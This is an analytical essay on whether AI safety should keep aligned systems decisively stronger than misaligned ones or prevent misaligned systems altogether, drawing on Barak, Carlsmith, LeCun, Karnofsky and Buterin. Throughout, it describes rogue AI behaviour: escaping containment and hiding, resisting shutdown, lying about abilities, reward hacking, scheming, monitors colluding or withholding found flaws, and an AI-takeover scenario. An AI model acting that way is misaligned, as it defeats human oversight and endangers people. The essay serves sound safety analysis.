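# Should AI safety aim to keep aligned systems stronger, or to prevent misaligned ones?

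## What the two goals are and how they differ

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns AI that is far more capable than people and pursues goals nobody meant to give it. Researchers broadly agree that such a system would be dangerous, but they disagree about what would count as success. Some hold that safety succeeds if aligned systems, which behave as people intend, stay much stronger collectively than misaligned ones, which do not. Others hold that it succeeds only if nobody ever builds a powerful misaligned system.

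*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) lists AI systems breaking into other people's computers and breaking out of their own containment as things that have already happened, and describes full escape as hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". Suppose a capable model does escape, copying itself from its developer's computers to servers elsewhere, where it earns money and hides, for purposes its developer would reject. Suppose also that nearly all other capable systems do what their operators want, and that they run on thousands of times as much hardware. Has AI safety failed?

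Someone who cares about relative strength would say that safety has not failed, or not yet. They would treat the escape as a serious incident and ask whether the well-behaved systems can find the runaway, repair what it attacks and keep it from growing. Someone who wants no such system at all would first ask how capable the runaway is. If it is little more than a competent hacker, they would see a fairly familiar kind of crime problem. If it outclasses the best human experts at nearly everything, they would say safety has already failed, even though nobody has been hurt yet.

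### Aligned, misaligned, superintelligent

An AI system is *aligned* if it reliably acts as the people responsible for it intend, within the limits they set. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, similarly defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity. The definition doesn't specify which entity, so "aligned" does not mean "good". *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) emphasizes this point, warning that a few people with a near-monopoly on aligned AI could dominate everyone else.

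A *misaligned* system pursues ends its overseers did not intend and would reject. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the narrower term "gone rogue" for the most worrying kind of misbehaviour, in which an AI seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities, escaping or gathering resources without permission. If this happens widely enough and nobody corrects it, rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up sidelined or dead, an outcome Carlsmith calls loss of control.

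Under his definition, an AI that a doomsday cult builds to destroy the world has not gone rogue when it tries to do so, because the cult intended exactly that. This complicates both goals. A world with no misaligned systems could still contain this one, and anyone comparing the strength of the two sides would have to count it with the attackers, even though it is obedient.

Alignment also comes in degrees. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) describes it as reasonable compliance, meaning that a system follows clear instructions exactly and, where they are unclear, follows their spirit in a way ordinary people would accept. He wants to measure its reliability in "nines". Commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, which is seven nines (99.99999%), and nobody yet knows how to make AI that reliable. In *The state of AI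 safety in four fake graphs*, Barak (2026) judged that newer models were more aligned on several measures but were not improving fast enough for the rising stakes. He listed dishonesty, weakness against deliberate attack and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating) as unsolved problems.

Dividing the world's AI into aligned and misaligned systems is a simplification, because a system that complies 99.9% of the time still misbehaves a million times in a billion tasks. Whether that is tolerable depends partly on the goal. Someone who wants to keep aligned systems stronger can accept these failures if each is small and other systems catch them, but someone who wants to prevent misaligned systems has to consider the worst thing a powerful system might do when it fails.

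*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Carlsmith defines it as AI that is much better than any human expert at basically every mental task where that is possible, which excludes tasks like playing tic-tac-toe. The term can also cover a group of systems. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne warn of "supernumerosity", in which millions of merely human-level AIs run much of the economy and the weapons.

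### Relative and absolute capability

The *balance-of-power goal* is to keep better-aligned systems, taken together, decisively more capable than misaligned ones. The name is slightly misleading, because in international relations a balance of power often means rough parity, where no state is strong enough to dominate the rest. In the comments on *Six thoughts on AI safety*, Barak said that misaligned systems would have to be "completely dominated", and compared the relation he had in mind to that between the United States and North Korea, not the United States and Russia.

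Keeping aligned systems stronger also differs from hoping that AIs will keep each other in check whatever their goals. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that rival misaligned superintelligences might plunder humans less if those humans could flee to a competitor, though he expects human welfare to suffer. Carlsmith doubts that a balance among AIs is much comfort. He points out that humans became the dominant species even though no single group of them rules the world and no group coordinated a takeover.

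The two goals differ in whether they focus on absolute or relative capability. Absolute capability is what a system can do by a fixed standard, such as finding one serious software flaw a day. Relative capability is how that compares with what others can do. A system that finds one flaw a day is dangerous if defenders find one a month, but much less so if they find and repair ten a day. Barak argues for the balance-of-power goal on the grounds that the damage a misaligned system can do depends on its relative power.

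Let *A* be the combined capability of the aligned systems and *M* that of the misaligned ones. The balance-of-power goal is to keep *M* / (*A* + *M*) below some small fraction. The prevention goal is to keep any misaligned system above a chosen capability level, *T*, from existing or operating freely.

Either goal can be met without the other. If one misaligned superintelligence exists alongside a thousand aligned ones of equal strength, prevention has failed, but the misaligned system has only about 0.1% of the total strength, which may well be small enough for the balance-of-power goal. If no individual system is superintelligent but ten million misaligned systems of ordinary human ability do most of the work, prevention has technically succeeded, while the balance-of-power goal has failed badly. A supporter of prevention would presumably reply that ten million systems acting together should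 count as one. That seems right, but then somebody has to monitor the combined strength of misaligned systems as well as individual machines.

### Three routes to prevention

People who want to prevent misaligned systems do not all favor the same policy. They might try to align every powerful system, avoid building such systems, or stop others from building them.

Aligning every system requires a technique that works, and every developer has to use it, including the hasty ones. On Carlsmith's definition, a developer solves the alignment problem by building superintelligent agents and becoming able to use their main abilities safely, without losing control. He acknowledges that one developer could do this too late, when a rogue AI is already loose or careless rivals hold most of the power. For all developers to use the technique, either the extra burden it adds, which researchers call the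 alignment tax, must be small enough for them to accept willingly, or somebody must make them accept it.

Carlsmith calls leaving the systems unbuilt "avoiding" the problem. When he wrote, he thought the world was still doing this, though perhaps not for much longer. Narrower AI, or agents only somewhat better than people, might still supply many of the benefits, but more slowly. The hard part is choosing the threshold. Cappelen and colleagues describe three possible bans. One would forbid anything more powerful than current systems, though they worry that the line would be fuzzy. Another would forbid all machine learning. The most radical would forbid artificial computation, including programming languages. To enforce a ban, they suggest treaties like those on chemical weapons, taboos like the one on human cloning, and controls on the specialised chips that large models need.

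Stopping other people's misaligned AI is an old idea in the field. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) recounts the early proposal for a self-improving "Friendly AI" that would in effect take over the world, partly to keep anyone else's unfriendly AI from getting out of control. ("Aligned" later replaced "friendly" as a more modest term.) *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a gentler version, in which the first people to control a superhuman aligned AI declare a worldwide moratorium, promise to share the benefits and use their AI to enforce it.

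Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, favored a national version, in which the United States would reach superintelligence first and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) objects that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home, and that the plan seems to assume China would not start a preventive war before the Americans succeeded.

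All these enforcement schemes depend on superior strength. An aligned system that polices the world has to be stronger than whatever it polices, so a person could try to keep aligned systems stronger as a means of preventing misaligned ones. Avoidance can also turn into enforcement. A treaty that every country keeps is a form of restraint, but it becomes enforcement if one country holds out and a coalition is ready to seize its chips.

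### The purity standard

The strictest form of prevention, which one critic calls the *purity standard*, counts even one powerful misaligned system as failure, however well the rest of the world copes with it. People who hold something like this position may not accept the label, since "purity" suggests fastidiousness and their reason is fear of irreversible harm. One basis for that fear is Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the suggestion that at some level of technology civilisation gets devastated by default.

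Milder forms of prevention tolerate weak misaligned systems, which already exist, and may also tolerate a strong one briefly. A commenter on Barak's essay described prevention as not allowing a rogue superintelligence "to exist for long or to do much", which allows for an escape if someone ends it quickly. Ending it quickly requires defenders who can overpower the system, so this version of prevention is close to the balance-of-power goal. Carlsmith also describes partial losses, in which rogue AIs end up controlling only some fraction of civilisation. He does not count these as a full loss of control, but under the purity standard they are failures like any other.

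The purity standard applies to the whole population of AI systems, whereas what Carlsmith calls complete alignment is a demand on each system. A completely aligned superintelligence would fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. Some researchers have thought this necessary, on the grounds that nobody could contain or correct a superintelligence and that slightly wrong values, pursued without limit, would ruin the future. Carlsmith does not assume this. A person could agree with him, accept systems that are merely obedient and correctable, and still hold to the purity standard by insisting that every powerful system be at least obedient and correctable.

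### One project or many

In their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how many superintelligences to expect. In a *unipolar* world, one superintelligence, or the project that controls it, shapes the future. A *multipolar* world has many superintelligences.

The balance-of-power goal is only loosely tied to having many AI projects, and prevention is only loosely tied to having one. A single company whose aligned systems are far stronger than one escaped copy meets the balance-of-power goal in a nearly unipolar world. Prevention can also succeed in a multipolar world, if a dozen countries all keep a ban. People who want defensive power spread among many holders do care about the number of projects, but they hold a third view.

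Replying to critics of their survival-stories paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offer a simple model for comparing the safety of unipolar and multipolar worlds. Let *p* be the chance that a superintelligence turns out aligned. A unipolar world has one superintelligence, so humanity survives with probability *p*. A multipolar world has many, and about a fraction *p* of them are aligned. If all of them bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones get roughly that fraction of the world's resources, and humanity survives on it. The expected share is *p* in both worlds, but anyone averse to risk would prefer a certain share of *p* to a probability *p* of getting everything.

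The paper then lists ways this could go wrong. The systems may fight. Misaligned systems may find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned ones present, and aligned systems may be weaker because of tradeoffs made for safety. The paper leaves open which world is better. The model also assumes that each system turns out aligned or misaligned independently, but if all of them share one flawed training method, their outcomes amount to a single draw. Even if the model holds, the outcome it describes falls short of the balance-of-power goal. With *p* at 0.6, 40% of the world's superintelligence is misaligned, and humanity survives by making deals with it.

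### Four ways to survive, and a fifth

The paper on survival stories sorts the futures in which humanity comes through the arrival of powerful AI, over a span of a few thousand years, by what saves it:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would get it there.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
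- **Oversight:** extremely powerful AI arrives, and people reliably detect and disable any system that does aim at destruction.

If AI reached a technical plateau, neither goal would be needed. Choosing not to build dangerous systems is a cultural plateau, and so is stopping others before they finish building them. Shutting down a system that someone has already finished looks more like oversight.

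Aligning every system falls under alignment in the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, though the paper sets a lower standard than the prevention goal does. They say that indifference is enough for humanity merely to survive. A superintelligence that ignored its makers and spent eternity on obscure mathematics would be misaligned by the definition above, but humanity would survive it.

The balance-of-power goal doesn't fit comfortably into any of the four survival stories. Oversight is closest, but there humans detect and disable the misaligned systems. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung described worlds with many superhuman systems, some or all of them misaligned and outside anyone's control, where humanity survives only because each system would stop the others from taking over. Such deadlocks were first classed as a limiting case of oversight, but the reply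 to Dung accepted a fifth, multipolar story, in which aligned AIs constrain misaligned ones. That story matches the balance-of-power goal, or comes close, but a deadlock among systems that are all misaligned does not.

The paper treats the stories as layers of protection, only one of which has to work. The chance of destruction is the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. With four layers that each have a 50% chance of working, it is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10% chance of working gets about 66%, and an optimist who gives each 90% gets one in ten thousand. A fifth layer with a 50% chance of working would halve any of these figures. According to the paper, overlooked stories probably wouldn't change the estimate much.

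Superiority also has to last. Cappelen and colleagues expect the race between dangerous abilities and protective ones to fluctuate, with new dangers sometimes arriving before anyone has a defence. They apply this to deadlocked AIs as well as to human overseers. Even if the risk of disaster is only one in a thousand each year, the chance of avoiding one for a thousand years is about 37%. The same calculation applies to bans, and Cappelen and colleagues note that opposition to a technology after a disaster hasn't lasted nearly that long in any of their examples.

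The layers can also interfere with each other. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

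## The case for keeping aligned systems decisively stronger

Boaz Barak argued for the balance-of-power goal in January 2025, in the last of his *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, headed "Humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence." Barak works at both OpenAI and Harvard, and he says the views are his own. He also says that none of his points are new and that he left out hedges to put each point in its strongest form.

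### Barak's argument

Barak begins with Kim Jong Un, whom he ranks among the most misaligned people in history. By the estimates he cites, North Korea has more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and it probably has chemical and biological weapons too. A country with that arsenal might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today North Korea is a pariah that ranks 178th in GDP per person. Barak takes this as evidence that relative power is what counts. He accepts that if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, it would succeed, but his argument is about a world in which many people have superintelligence.

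The example of North Korea has limits. The country built nuclear weapons even though much stronger countries wanted to stop it, and it presumably refrains from using them because its leaders would not survive the retaliation. An AI with copies hidden in a dozen countries might have less to fear.

Barak next treats compute, the processing power that AI runs on, as a rough measure of intelligence. People can use it for attack, defence or neutral commercial work. He says the world stays orderly at present because the resources that go to defence, policing and other ways of keeping the peace far exceed those of criminals, terrorists and rogue states. If the defenders' intelligence exceeds the attackers' in the same way, that order should survive. His comparison leaves out the neutral uses. An aligned system that writes advertisements does nothing to stop an attack, so having most of the world's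 compute on the aligned side helps only if enough of it goes to defence.

Barak accepts that intelligence might help attackers more than defenders, which would change the ratio that defenders need, but he thinks the attackers' advantage can't be infinite. He also doubts that intelligence is what attackers lack. He argues that before Pearl Harbor, 9/11 and the October 7 attack on Israel, the defenders could often have used more of it, both as reasoning ability and as information about the enemy. Better forecasting might even have deterred the attackers, since the attacks mostly failed to advance their aims. This is less reassuring when the attacker is an AI, because one that forecasts well could wait until it was likely to win.

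A finite advantage can also be too large to overcome. A commenter on *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825. Deflecting it would have taken finite effort, but far more than people could have mustered at the time.

Barak plots an attacker's damage against effort as an S-shaped curve. Damage rises slowly at first, then rapidly, and levels off near the top because it is so hard to kill everyone. A stronger defence stretches the curve sideways, so the attacker needs more effort to do the same damage. As evidence, Barak says that killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing as many in a series of small ones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that terrorists may just see little to gain from higher death tolls.

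Barak guessed that killing 99% of people would take ten times as much effort as killing 90%, or perhaps more, while Greenblatt guessed about twice as much. Barak granted that it isn't very reassuring if an attacker can kill only 90% of people. The curve relating effort to deaths is mainly an argument that extinction would be hard to cause, and a misaligned AI might take control of the world long before it reached the point where more effort adds few deaths.

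Finally, Barak expects a dominant aligned side to discover dangerous technologies first, which would give everyone time to prepare. One of his examples is SILEX, a technique that could make nuclear weapons cheaper to produce. This expectation is why he rejects the vulnerable world hypothesis. But he also notes in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) that when one side develops an offensive technology, its adversaries become more likely to develop it too, because the details leak or because they learn that it is possible. Defenders who investigate a weapon to prepare for it may therefore shorten their own head start.

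*Machines of Faithful Obedience* accepts that a misaligned superintelligence could do massive harm, and it doesn't promise safety. It denies only that there is some absolute level of intelligence at which a single misaligned system would doom humanity. It gives two conditions for living with bad AIs. First, the vast majority of inference compute (the compute that runs AI models after training) has to go to systems that faithfully obey responsible people. Second, people have to work to shift the balance between attack and defence towards the defender, for instance by building up vaccine production before AI makes it easier to engineer a virus.

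### How much stronger is "dominated"?

Barak compares aligned and misaligned AI to the United States and North Korea, rather than the United States and Russia, so his standard requires aligned systems to be much stronger. Russia and the United States have nuclear arsenals of similar size, and either could destroy the other. If aligned and misaligned AI were matched that evenly, humanity would be relying on deterrence between two superintelligent camps, an arrangement Barak does not defend.

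In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Barak added a reason for thinking that a very large lead helps more than a moderate one. Standard game theory assumes that both players know all the available moves and can calculate without limit. Barak points out that a much more intelligent player could predict its opponent's strategy and find moves the opponent doesn't know exist. If intelligence grows with compute, and the good actors have far more compute and use it wisely, many contests that would otherwise favour the attacker could favour the defender.

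This is plausible for something like computer intrusion, where each side tries to outthink the other. It is less obvious where physical processes determine how hard defence is. Predicting an attacker's plan helps a lot before it releases a pathogen, but afterwards somebody still has to manufacture vaccines and get them to people. Barak himself thinks that AI will probably favour defenders in cybersecurity and is less sure about biology.

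### Detection before refusal

Stronger aligned systems can't stop an attacker nobody has noticed. Another of Barak's six thoughts is that detection matters more than prevention. By "prevention" he means getting a model to refuse harmful requests, which is much narrower than the goal of preventing misaligned systems. He quotes Butler Lampson, a former colleague at Microsoft Research, who used to say that the alarm, not the lock, protects a house from burglars.

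Someone determined to build a biological weapon won't give up because a chatbot refuses to help. They can combine public information, help from other people and whatever partial help they get from AI. Refusal also blocks people with good reasons for asking, since many questions have both good and bad uses. Barak imagines a biology question that 90% of people ask for a good reason and 10% for a bad one. The model often can't tell them apart, so refusing would fail the 90%. It can instead answer everyone and quietly flag the question for investigation. Developers can therefore flag requests on much weaker suspicion than they would need to refuse them.

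Repetition also favours detection, because an attacker needs to get past a model's refusals only once but has to evade a monitor on every request. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and an attacker tries 100 variations. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a monitor catches only 5% of suspicious requests and the attacker's plan requires 100 of them, the chance of escaping notice is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, again assuming independence. In practice, a trick that fools the monitor once will often fool it again, so the real chance of escape is higher, but each extra step the attacker has to take still makes detection more likely.

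Detection can deter people as well. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak describes a North Korean intelligence officer who is thinking of using an American model for something illicit. The officer may as well try if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but an attempt that might expose the whole plan could cost the officer's life.

These examples are about people misusing obedient AI. It's harder to say how well detection works against an AI that hides its own intentions, although Barak thinks some detection will always be necessary if even a small fraction of AIs are misaligned. His optimism rests on what he calls bounded misalignment. He thinks current models may cut corners on a task or pursue it too eagerly, but don't secretly work towards an unrelated goal. If that is right, a monitoring model has no hidden goal to share with the model it watches, and adding monitors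 makes it more likely that one will notice a failure, which wouldn't be true if they all colluded.

Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that the ability to use models to monitor other models was perhaps the best news in AI safety so far. He added that researchers need to keep checking whether this remains true, and he acknowledged that scheming becomes harder to measure as models get better at recognising their situation.

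Monitoring has drawbacks even when it works. Barak says developers may use more compute to watch AI systems than to run them. A government could also use the same monitoring against its own citizens. To guard against this, he proposes letting only AI monitors read the data, under strict rules about what they may report.

### A constant share of compute

Some people hope to build an AI that can do AI research at an expert level, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy powerful systems. Barak thinks developers will never be able to delay deployment this way. AI abilities improve unevenly and many competing companies deploy them as they arrive, so by the time anyone has a superhuman AI safety researcher, AI will already be running in places where it can do great harm.

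He also doesn't expect one brilliant idea to solve the problem. He compares AI safety to computer security, which depends on many layers of protection that people must build in advance. An AI that discovers software flaws would be little help if nobody had set up a way to send out digitally signed updates. People can also be slow to act on what researchers find. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for computing digital fingerprints of files, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

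Barak therefore wants a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute always to go to safety research, monitoring and reducing harm. One advantage is that defence then grows automatically as AI grows. He doesn't name a fraction, and it would be hard to choose one, because nobody knows how quickly AI becomes more reliable as more compute goes to safety. In cryptography, the defender can lengthen a key with little effort, and the attacker's work then increases exponentially. If it increased only with the square of the defender's effort, security would take much more effort. Barak says we don't yet know what the relationship will be for alignment.

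It's also unclear who would make companies keep to the fraction. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* predicts that the market will provide too little safety, because companies compete to release products first and the rare disasters mostly harm other people. Like a ban, the balance-of-power goal therefore needs rules that bind competitors and a way to check that they comply.

### Good AI against bad AI

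Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has been making a simpler version of the argument for about a decade. He is now a professor at New York University and executive chairman of the startup AMI Labs (Brown University, 2026). In a Facebook post reproduced in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he suggested that if someone built a malevolent general AI, we could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it, though he marked the suggestion as not really serious. He argued that if both had the same compute, the narrow AI would win because the general one would also have to spend resources on taking over the world.

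LeCun repeated the idea, apparently in earnest, in an online argument, which The Next Web (2019) covered in October. In the transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he claims that a machine designed only to neutralise an evil superintelligence will win every time if the two have similar compute, because specialised machines always beat general ones. That rule looks weaker now that general-purpose models do much of the work that once needed specialised programs.

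The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who was on LeCun's side, suggested "protector robots" whose only aim would be to stop other robots from killing people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, found this terrifying. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, took Russell's worry to be that the protectors would carry weapons and could turn out misaligned themselves. LeCun replied that they would be more like police than soldiers and would have authority only over AI systems. This doesn't really answer the objection, since a misaligned police robot might exceed its authority.

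By January 2024 LeCun was using the argument to defend publishing powerful models openly. He told TIME that openness would speed up progress and that the "bad guys" would always trail behind. If somebody built a badly behaved AI, he said, smarter and better-behaved ones would take it down, just as police and armies stop people who behave badly. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which good AIs wouldn't have if anyone could download a powerful model. LeCun answered that many Americans own powerful weapons even though only the police may legally use force, and the interviewer questioned how well that was working. A better reply might have been that defenders can run the same public models on far more hardware, but their safety would then come from the hardware rather than from openness.

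Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, also compares AI with human policing. She argues that good people have kept dangerous people more or less under control for thousands of years, and that this is strong evidence that good AIs will be able to do the same with rogue ones. She thinks the evidence is mixed on whether AI will favour attack or defence, but leans slightly towards defence.

A critic replied with the counterexample of the Spanish conquistadors, who overthrew civilisations not obviously weaker than their own. Rogue AIs might also differ from human criminals, who are about as intelligent as the police, can't copy themselves, and have to sleep. The historical record shows that a cooperative majority can usually control a minority with similar abilities, which supports Belrose's conclusion only if rogue AIs have no large advantage.

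In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, describes in more detail how AIs might check one another. He suggests training some systems to find and patch security holes before other systems exploit them. Others could criticise each other's plans, carry out random audits, or examine each other's internal workings for signs of dangerous aims.

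An AI that finds a security hole might save it for later instead of reporting it. To discourage this, Karnofsky suggests that developers reward the AI only for finding and patching holes. They can also train several different systems for the job and give each one credit only for holes the others missed. A system that kept quiet would then score badly, and it couldn't be sure that the others would keep quiet too.

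Karnofsky doesn't treat this as a guarantee. The auditors might find that they do best by cooperating with the systems they audit, and people might be unable to judge an argument between two AIs much cleverer than they are. He compares this to an eight-year-old trying to decide which of two adults is lying. Both problems get worse if AI advances very quickly.

*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a dilemma in which moving too fast could cause a catastrophe, while moving too slowly could let someone less careful cause one. One response is to deploy AI urgently once it is safe, so that it can protect people from less careful developers' systems. According to the host, Wiblin, Karnofsky suggested in a July 2025 interview that responsible companies could have their AIs detect and counter rogue ones. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*,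 he puts the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if humanity stays reckless. LeCun is far more confident, and told TIME that the idea of an existential threat from AI was "preposterous".

### How large a misaligned share is tolerable?

A simple model shows how much depends on the resources needed for attack relative to defence. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

Let the world's total AI capability be 1. A share *m* of it is misaligned, and all of that share attacks. The aligned systems have the remaining 1 − *m* and spend a fraction *s* of it on defence, while the rest does ordinary work. Let *k* be the offence-defence ratio, the number of units of defence needed to offset one unit of attack. The defence holds if

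*s*(1 − *m*) ≥ *km*.

Solving for *m* gives the largest misaligned share that the defenders can withstand, which is the tolerable share:

*m** = *s* / (*s* + *k*).

Suppose the aligned systems spend a tenth of their capability on defence, so *s* = 0.1. The last column below gives the smallest number of systems, if the world's capability is divided equally among them, at which the defence can withstand one misaligned system.

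| Offence-defence ratio *k* | Tolerable share *m** | Systems needed to withstand one misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 9% | 11 |
| 10 | about 1% | 101 |
| 100 | about 0.1% | 1,001 |

When attack and defence are equally efficient (*k* = 1), the aligned side still needs about ten times the total capability of the misaligned side, because nine-tenths of aligned capability is being used for other things. When *k* is 100, it needs about a thousand times as much. As *k* grows further, *m** approaches zero, and keeping misaligned systems weak becomes nearly the same as not having any.

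The two goals also require the same thing if there are few powerful systems. Among ten equally strong superintelligences, one misaligned system has 10% of total capability, which is too much even when *k* is 1. Keeping aligned systems stronger would then mean preventing every misaligned superintelligence, as the purity standard requires. Barak's goal differs most from the purity standard when capability is spread over thousands of systems or when defence takes few resources.

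Devoting more capability to defence helps, but only up to a point. If the aligned systems devoted all of theirs (*s* = 1), they could withstand a misaligned share of 50% when *k* is 1, but only about 1% when *k* is 100. Barak gave the example of 50 biology experts trying to do as much damage as possible and 5,000 trying to stop them. To have that hundredfold advantage while using a tenth of its capability for defence, the aligned side would need about 99.9% of the total. It's disputed whether a hundredfold advantage would be enough in biology.

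The model may be too pessimistic. In it, every misaligned system attacks with all its resources, while most aligned systems keep doing their ordinary jobs. LeCun imagined the reverse, a defender with a single purpose against an attacker with several. Misaligned systems that want different things might not attack together, and if Barak is right about game theory, *k* would fall as the aligned side pulled ahead. The model may also be too optimistic, because it includes only one kind of attack. Real defenders have to guard against many kinds at once, and an attacker can choose one they have neglected.

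### Conditions for the argument to work

For superiority to keep people safe, all of the following have to be true:

- Aligned systems have nearly all of the world's AI capability, and responsible people direct them.
- Their larger share of resources gives them a correspondingly larger influence over what happens.
- The offence-defence ratio is low enough for them to cope with every kind of attack that could be catastrophic.
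- They spend enough of their capability on defence before an attack begins.
- They discover dangerous technologies early enough to build and deploy defences.
- They can detect misaligned systems, including ones that behave well while anyone is watching.
- The systems that people count as aligned really are aligned, and no shared flaw turns many of them at once.

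## The case for spreading defensive power among many holders

Barak's conditions do not require control of the aligned systems to be spread among many holders. One government could run nearly all of them and still meet the balance-of-power goal, as long as it acted responsibly and its systems stayed aligned. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks such a world would be dangerous. He wants many governments, cities, companies and individuals to be able to protect themselves, so that they have some chance even if the world's strongest AI is hostile.

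### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a forecast written as a story. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world and covers the prairies and icecaps with factories. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons that have spread unnoticed, and drones hunt down the survivors.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that in the AI 2027 scenario the leading AI gains enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings by then. He leaves aside whether superhuman AI will arrive as soon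 as the scenario predicts and whether it will be dangerous by default.

This is a fair criticism of the story, but it assumes that the second-strongest AI is not far behind and is on our side. Buterin accepts the first assumption. He thinks defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

He also asks the defenders only to deter an attack, which is easier than defeating one. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it. That seems right for an AI that expects to keep its position, but one that expects its owners to replace it next month has less to lose by trying.

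Buterin names three preconditions for this approach. The leading AI must not control the people or other AIs that run physical security everywhere. It must not be able to hack and disable every country's or city's defences at once. And it must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

He thinks the first could be either centralised or decentralised. Some countries have centralised police forces and others have local ones, and governments that rebuild their security around AI could all buy from one supplier or combine local and open-source technology.

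Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about hacking than most experts. An attacker with sole access to a superhuman bug-finder would find plenty of bugs. But once software developers have equally good tools, they can find the bugs before they release the code, and Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run. As support, he cites a fall in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he took from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. That is weak evidence, but the argument about access does not really depend on it.

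Buterin wants everyone to have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. He worries less about superhuman persuasion if people have this help, because the persuader would face a person assisted by a slightly weaker AI. Message Checker, a Taiwanese app, already does something similar by scanning messages on a user's phone. Buterin admits that getting everyone to adopt such tools quickly would be very hard, but on a short timeline it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

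### Armoured sheep and hunted wolves

Buterin sums up his preference in defensive technology as "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". Armoring the sheep means making the targets harder to hurt, with cleaner indoor air and better-verified software and hardware. Hunting the wolves means finding and stopping every dangerous actor. People who accept Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis often conclude that this requires a single dominant power with universal surveillance.

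He prefers armour because a hostile AI could take over a surveillance system and use it to attack, but could do little with an air filter. Armour also doesn't threaten other countries, whereas building the means to hunt down threats inside their borders gives them cause to arm in response.

If an escaped AI gets steadily more capable, protection that works this year might not work next year, and somebody will have to find the AI and shut it down. Barak's programme includes protective measures, such as spare vaccine production, but a good deal of it is detection, with monitors that search for suspicious behaviour and report it.

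Buterin applies the same reasoning to companies and countries. He objects to the idea that the only way forward is to build one dominant AI, make sure it is aligned and help it win the race. If that AI later turned out to be misaligned, nobody else would be strong enough to correct it. He also expects political pressure to tie such a project closely to the military, which he thinks would make alignment harder. So he sees an American race to beat China as a source of risk, and would rather slow the most advanced AI through a treaty on advanced hardware, with no exemption for armed forces.

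### Dominance in sum without a dominant holder

Barak wants aligned systems to be dominant collectively, while Buterin wants no single holder to dominate. These goals are compatible in principle, and Barak pictures a world in which many people have superintelligence. The simple model from the previous section shows what achieving both would require.

Barak's argument requires the combined capability share of all misaligned systems to stay below the tolerable share, *m** = *s* / (*s* + *k*), where *s* is the fraction of aligned capability that goes to defence and *k* is the offence-defence ratio. Buterin wants the world to survive the failure of any one holder, including the biggest. When a holder's systems go wrong, its whole share moves to the attacking side, so the biggest holder's share must also be below *m**.

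The world has to spread its AI more thinly as the attacker's advantage (*k*) grows. Even if everyone else puts everything into defence in an emergency (*s* = 1), no holder can safely have more than half the world's capability when *k* is 1, or more than about 1% when *k* is 100.

Spreading defensive power thinly is only an improvement if most holders get alignment right. With *s* = 0.1 and *k* = 1, as before, *m** is about 9%. If each project independently has a 5% chance of producing misaligned systems, one project that holds everything fails 5% of the time. With a hundred equal projects, disaster requires at least ten to be misaligned, which happens about 3% of the time, and with a thousand the risk almost vanishes. If each project's chance of misalignment is 20% instead, the single project fails 20% of the time, but among a hundred projects the misaligned share will almost certainly exceed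 9%, and the defence fails.

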